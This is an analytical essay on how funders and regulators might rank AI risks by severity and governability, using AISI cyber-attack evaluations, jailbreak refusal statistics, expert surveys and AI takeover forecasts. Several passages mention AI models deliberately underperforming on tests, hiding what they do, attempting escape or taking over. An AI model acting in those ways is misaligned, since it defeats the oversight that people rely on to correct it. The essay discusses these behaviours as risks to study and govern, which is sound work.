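A pandemic engineered with AI could kill more people than almost anything else in the table, yet governments could require every DNA supplier in their country to screen orders. Most of the companies that shipped disguised influenza DNA could have checked more carefully. Their failure shows how badly the world governs this risk today, but not that the risk is ungovernable.

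The rating is still uncertain because some countries may not pass such a law, and some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site. Filtering training data could help too. In October 2026 AISI found it effective for open-weight protein models, though the effect may not survive fine-tuning.

The "medium" rating for misaligned models covers a wide range of possibilities. Suppose developers have an even chance of finding reliable ways to control models, which would remove 80% of the expected harm, and could otherwise remove only 10%. The average is 45%, which is far from either outcome.

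The severity of this risk is just as unclear. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties they examined, and the two studies on whether models can copy themselves had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less well established than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. A regulator that demanded equally good evidence for every risk would tend to neglect this one.

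### Milder and easier to govern

Biased loan decisions and cloned-voice fraud are the easiest risks in the table to govern, but they can still grow if nobody governs them. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards, including many cases of fraud and impersonation. The monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Journalists may be paying more attention to AI, so actual incidents may have grown more slowly. Still, these figures give little sign that the available remedies are keeping up.

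### How quickly severity can change

Any such table goes out of date. AISI's tests of hacking skills show how much one part changed between April and December 2026.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network was weakly defended, and Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. By May, a newer version had finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed the industrial simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

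AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

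AISI has had trouble keeping its forecasts current. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). That change raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

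These tests measure what models can do, which is only one part of expected harm. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. So well-protected targets may still be fairly safe.

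Even so, the expert panel finished its work in November 2025, before any of these results. If its 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks was right at the time, it is probably too low now, unless defences have improved as quickly as the models.

### How quickly governability can change

Governability can rise as developers improve their safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a real attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts would also give OpenAI more chances to notice the account.

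Publishing a model's weights can undo such gains in a day. In the browser example, the law and the browser maker could together prevent 63% of the harm. Suppose a developer outside the law's reach now publishes an equally good model, and nine-tenths of the harm that the law would have stopped happens anyway. The law then prevents only 6.4% of the harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). With the browser maker's 24%, the total is 29% (1 − 0.936 × 0.76), so the risk is less than half as governable as before.

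In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, and that by the time people know, changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case because the developer has little more than its own tests to go on when deciding whether to publish, and attackers may later reveal abilities that those tests missed.

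Hosted models give some warning of what open-weight models will later be able to do. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, the gap AISI measured in the summer, one will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the sudden gains of 2026, so a match could take longer. Until then, most attackers who want those abilities have to send their requests through OpenAI's machines.

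## Which risks to work on first

The European AI Office has 36 people to evaluate models, and a charity might have $10 million to spend on making AI safer. Neither can work on every risk at once. There are at least four plausible rules for choosing which risks to work on first, and they often result in different choices.

### Start with the most severe risk

The simplest rule is to work on the most severe risk first. This is the best choice if the aim is to prevent as much expected harm as possible and a given amount of effort removes about the same share of any risk, because 5% of a large harm is more than 5% of a small one. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, gives similar advice. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, an organisation should rank risks by their impact, weighted by likelihood, and then divide its effort in proportion to expected harm.

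The second premise is clearly false. Ten million dollars spent persuading the United States and China to slow down might achieve nothing, while the same money spent checking DNA suppliers could remove much of the risk of an engineered pandemic.

A supporter of the rule can reply that risks differ far more in severity than in how much effort can reduce them. If one risk is a thousand times as severe as another, reducing it by 0.01% does as much good as reducing the other by 10%. This is a good reason to ignore minor risks, but it doesn't help much in choosing among grave ones. The expert panel's estimates for the gravest risks have overlapping intervals, and the catastrophes could differ greatly in size.

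### Start with the most governable risk

A realistic combination of actors can reduce some risks much more than others. Effort does good only if it reduces harm, so it seems people should start with the risks that such a combination can reduce most, such as biased loan decisions and cloned-voice fraud.

A risk that is more governable doesn't necessarily deserve attention first. Governability is the share of a harm that could be removed, and removing 60% of a small harm may do less good than removing 1% of a huge one. It also measures the total reduction possible, whereas a funder needs to know what additional effort would achieve. A bank that has to refund fraud victims already has a good reason to stop fraud, so another campaign asking it to do so may add little.

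The rule is easier to defend if early successes make later ones easier. A regulator that spends a year examining loan models will finish with trained staff, powers that courts have tested and a working system for complaints. Some of this will help with harder risks, but checking a loan model for bias does little to prepare its staff to catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

### Build leverage where severe risks lack it

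Several of the most serious risks are hard to govern, so much of the total expected harm may come from risks that nobody can yet do much about. These risks can become easier to govern, but the necessary powers often take years to build, which means someone has to start building them before they are needed.

The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose is an example. It would be the ability to monitor and evaluate frontier AI work and, if necessary, enforce limits on it. Governments could also use it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control have a reason to help pay for it.

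Countries may never sign the treaty, and fraud victims will have kept losing money in the meantime. Funders can limit this danger by setting tests along the way. For example, they could give a verification team two years to show that it can find a secret training run in a data centre whose operators are trying to hide it.

Even if the effort succeeds, a government may abuse its new power. Before the power exists, legislators can reduce this danger by deciding who may use it and who can review its use.

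### Act before leverage disappears

It makes sense to start with work that won't be possible later, even if the work that can wait is somewhat more valuable. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data only before it publishes the weights. Governments can require meters inside chips only while a few companies make all the advanced ones.

Anyone can claim that a risk is urgent. A legislature in a hurry may pass a bad law that lasts for decades, and people who rush from one deadline to the next may never get to a larger problem that has no deadline. A claim of urgency is more credible if the person making it can name what people will lose and roughly when. If the date is uncertain, it is safer to begin with reversible steps. For example, a company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once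 they are public.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way to combine severity with what effort can achieve is to ask about a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that multiplying them gives the good done by one more unit of resources, such as a year of work or a dollar. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

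- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they spend on it.
- Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more unit would increase those resources.

Problems vary a lot in tractability. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources devoted to an easy problem might reduce its damage by 10–100%, but doubling them for a problem where progress is slow might solve only an additional 1% of it.

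Here is an example with two invented risks, where a unit of effort might be a small team working for a year:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 | 20 |
| Units of effort already at work | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the harm that doubling the effort would remove | 20% | 30% |
| Increase in effort from one more unit | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the harm that one more unit would remove | 2% | 15% |
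| Harm that one more unit would remove | 2 | 3 |

Risk B wins by 3 to 2, although Risk A is five times as severe. B is slightly more tractable, but the main reason is that so few people are working on it. (The calculation assumes that a 10% increase in effort achieves a tenth of what doubling it would.)

If "tractability" means how much progress another $10 million would bring, it already reflects how much work other people are doing, and multiplying it by neglectedness counts that work twice. The framework also assumes that extra effort does less good as a field gets more crowded. This is wrong for a weakest-link risk, because persuading the last of ten developers to comply may do more good than persuading the first nine. For such a risk, a lot of existing work can be a reason to add more.

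### When to build leverage first

Suppose a funder has two units to spend, and can use the first to try to build a new power over Risk A. If this succeeds, the next unit will remove 10% of A's harm instead of 2%. Spending both units on B would remove 6, assuming that B's returns stay at 3 per unit. Spending the first on building and the second on A would remove 10 if the building succeeds, and 2 if it fails. With a probability of success *p*, the two plans are equal when

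10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 6

which gives *p* = 0.5. So building for A matches B only if it has at least an even chance of success. If the funder would notice a failure in time to spend the second unit on B instead, a probability of 0.43 is enough.

The answer changes if the funder has longer to use the new power. Suppose each unit takes a year, and after some deadline no further work on either risk will help.

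| Years until the deadline | Harm removed by working only on B | Probability of success at which building for A does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None, since there is no time to use the new power |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.22 |

A long project can therefore be a good bet with five years to go and a waste of money with one.

A deadline can also apply to only one risk. Suppose no new power is available, and a developer will publish its weights at the end of the year, after which nobody can reduce Risk A. Work on B can wait, but there is only one useful unit of it to do. Working on A this year and B next year removes 2 + 3 = 5. Working on B first removes only 3, because it is then too late to work on A. So A should come first, despite its lower return. But if there were two useful units of work on B, each removing 3, doing both would remove 6, and A's deadline wouldn't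 matter. A deadline can change the order of two jobs that are both worth doing, but it doesn't justify spending money on a job that would otherwise be a poor use of it.

### Sorting by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report matches each kind of situation with a response instead of ranking risks by priority. It assesses urgency by whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how long people have to intervene. It assesses potential consequences by how far the harm could reach, how long it could last, and whether people could reverse it.

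| | Harm is limited and easy to correct | Harm is widespread and hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain it quickly, warn people and help victims | Test systems before deployment, and keep the ability to take over or shut them down |
| Less urgent | Manage it routinely, with periodic reviews | Monitor it over the long term and adjust early |

Cloned-voice fraud would probably go in the top left, an engineered pandemic in the top right, and job losses in the bottom right. Sorting the risks this way is useful because different people can respond to all of them at once. A bank's fraud team can't test models for biological dangers, so its work on fraud takes no effort away from that testing.

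But the scheme suggests how to respond to a risk without considering governability, that is, whether the response would work and who could carry it out. It also has no numerical thresholds, so two officials might put the same risk in different boxes. It handles slow harms worst. The gradual loss of human influence looks less urgent because its effects build up over years, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right that voters will lose influence as it proceeds, the time to intervene may run out before the harm is obvious.

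### Which research to fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to compare 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. The experts rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. These are four of the highest-ranked areas, followed by three that the experts thought important but hard:

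| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
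| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages, so forecasting came first with 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. The order could easily change, because only 53 of the 515 researchers they invited took part, and most areas got only a few ratings. If one more expert had given forecasting a 2 for importance, its score would have dropped to 18.06, which ties for eighth place. O'Brien and colleagues mostly recruited people who had published in these areas, and who may favour their own fields.

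The ranking's broad pattern is more convincing than its exact order. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities. Research on hidden abilities, including whether models deliberately do badly on tests, scored well across 16 ratings (4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability).

Security work was rated low on tractability partly because the question assumed a budget of ten million dollars. That may not be enough to protect a leading developer's weights, but the developer can spend far more and can rebuild its own systems. A charity might therefore sensibly fund tests and leave most of the security work to developers and governments. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated security programmes over two to five years.

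An older survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether 27 measures for developers would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and bias. The experts rated three measures highest. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70–86% agreed about assessing risks before deployment, and 62–87% agreed about independent audits before deployment.

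Those experts assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. The results are therefore better evidence of what could work than of what will happen. Two years later, most of the countries that the World Internet Conference examined still lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents, even though the experts liked incident reporting best. It is a good early choice because governments can set it up without a technical breakthrough.

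Verification and defence deserve more money than a ranking of technical areas might suggest. Verification has little value until countries want an agreement, but they may refuse to negotiate one if nobody knows how to check it. Work on defence, such as repairing software, keeps much of its value when a developer publishes a dangerous model, so it is a good hedge in case other measures fail.

### Who should run which tests

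Tests reduce harm only if the right people run them and somebody acts on the results. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the work into three layers, according to what the tests examine:

| Layer | Example: misinformation | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the model gets facts wrong | The developer |
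| Human interaction | Whether users believe the errors | The company that builds the product |
| Systemic impact | Whether public trust in the news declines | Governments and other third parties |

Work on one layer doesn't have to wait for work on another. A government can study the economic effects of similar technologies before a developer has finished training its model. The division isn't strict, since independent auditors may also test capabilities, and one company may both train a model and sell the product.

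Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that developers mostly tested capabilities. Research since then has been similarly skewed. Only 4% of the AI companies' papers that Strauss and colleagues examined dealt with high-stakes topics. The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-deployment testing, while their attention to bias declined.

The 4% figure shows that companies neglect these subjects, but not that another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. One obstacle is that outsiders can't do much of the work without data. Developers hold the records of how people use their models, and may not want to publish findings that hurt sales or invite lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers structured access to these records, with some legal protection for companies that provide it. This would be a fairly cheap way to build leverage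 if the access also protects users' privacy.

Some tests aren't worth running. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measuring people's sensitive traits may put those people at risk or invade their privacy. They add that no set of tests can cover every danger, especially for a general-purpose model whose eventual uses are unknown. A funder that spends its whole budget on tests will have no money left to address the dangers they miss.

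### The danger of choosing easy work

Ranking projects by their returns can favour whatever is easiest to measure. O'Brien and colleagues asked about "measurable" progress within two years, which suits a new test better than a treaty that might take ten years. They acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term and expensive research. A funder who followed such ratings could finish every project on time and still have no effect on the concentration of power.

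A low rating can also become self-fulfilling. If nobody works on the race between states because it looks hopeless, nobody will find out whether it is. How much a given effort will reduce a hard risk is usually a guess, and small studies can improve that guess before anyone commits much money. In the example above, learning that the new power over Risk A had a 70% chance of success would reverse the funder's decision about how to spend the two units.

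One solution is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a third, for severe risks that have no good remedies yet, and to judge that work by whether it creates new options. The right share depends on what others are doing. Banks often gain from reducing fraud, and software companies from fixing their products, but hardly anyone makes money from checking whether a foreign government is keeping its promises.

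Still, work doesn't deserve priority just because it is hard. Some risks may stay ungovernable no matter how much people spend on them, and a project that has missed several of its own milestones should lose its funding.

### Whom to regulate first

For legislators, screening by DNA suppliers is the clearest priority, because several rules for choosing which risks to work on first support it. A pandemic would be extremely severe, governments know how to require screening, and most suppliers in the influenza test shipped the disguised fragments.

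The developers of the most capable models should come next, because there are few of them and nobody else can correct a misaligned model. Two duties especially worth creating early are to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing their weights and to let independent experts examine models that the company uses only internally.

The existing regulators of banks and other deployers can examine loan models at the same time, since most of their staff couldn't easily move to inspecting AI laboratories anyway. The order matters only where risks compete for the same resources, such as legislators' time and the few people who can evaluate a frontier model.

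Some powers are worth creating before anyone plans to use them. A regulator might need to order a temporary stop to a training run, or to obtain a cloud company's records quickly after an accident. If a legislature writes these powers before an emergency, it has time to add limits, such as requiring a judge's approval within a few days. During an emergency, it might create a broader power and forget to end it.

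### Halting, adapting and repairing

People disagree about priorities largely because they accept different premises. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt to frontier development, expect humans to lose control of AI by default and think this would probably lead to human extinction. If they are right, reducing fraud would matter little by comparison. They also doubt that defence can keep up with attack, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem easier to use for attack than to defend against.

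Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has reached a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The main weakness of a halt is its low tractability, since neither Washington nor Beijing currently wants one. Barnett and Scher also expect that it might have to last for decades. The Off Switch therefore matters to their case, because governments could begin building it before a halt.

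Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into resilience and better institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think defences that depend on keeping models away from attackers will eventually fail. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the technology does. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, though they accept that doing so can gain time.

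In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, which the institute published in May 2026, is harsher about forecasts of superintelligence. It traces these forecasts to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls their continued influence a scandal.

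Resilience works best when harm comes as a series of smaller events, because people can recover and learn between them. A hospital can restore its records after one attack and be better prepared for the next. Resilience helps less against a single event from which nobody recovers. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by calling for a broad set of defences that includes alignment, but their ordering makes more sense if such an event is unlikely in the next few years.

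A third group would begin with present harms. Strauss and colleagues object that AI companies' risk disclosures focus on malicious use, when ordinary commercial use may do as much harm. Present harms have identifiable victims, and people can often measure whether a remedy works. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give direct answers later scored about 17% lower in exams than students who hadn't used AI. A school could change the tutor and find out within a term whether results improved.

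People have to act on irreversible harms before there are victims, but work on present harms can also prepare them for later ones. For example, a system for reporting an agent's small mistakes could also record its attempts to escape.

These groups have more projects in common than you would expect from their arguments. Inspectors enforcing a halt, researchers studying resilience and lawyers helping a harmed teenager all need information that developers now keep to themselves. A funder who can't decide between the camps could start with incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

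### What shorter forecasts change

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

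Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

These forecasts could easily change again. By spring, one member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly moved. The November forecast relies heavily on one company's data, and the group published it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain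 errors. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

Still, the forecast matters even to a funder who only partly believes it. Suppose there is a 50% chance, the middle of the 35–65% range, that work on Risks A and B stops being useful after one year, and that otherwise it stays useful for five. Spending a unit a year on B would remove 9 on average, halfway between 3 and 15. Building leverage over A would then need a 31% chance of success to do as well, compared with 22% if the funder were sure of having five years. With a 65% chance of the short deadline, it would need 39%. Shorter forecasts therefore weaken the case for slow projects but don't rule them out, because a slow project can still reduce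 risk if the forecast is wrong.

The forecast of a crisis in 2027 counts most strongly in favour of work that can finish that year. Developers can improve security and the monitoring of their internal agents without waiting for a law. This is particularly urgent if Lifland and colleagues are right that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights. The EU can hire more evaluators under existing law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. Legislators who take the forecast seriously could bring the inspection powers forward and leave the slower rules for later. Meters inside chips would arrive too late for a crisis in 2027, but they may still be worth building in case progress takes longer.

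Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least substantially slow, frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would push back the deadline. In the example, building the new power over Risk A is a waste of money when the deadline is one year away. Moving the deadline to five years would make it worth funding at any chance of success above 22%, as long as somebody used the extra time to build it.
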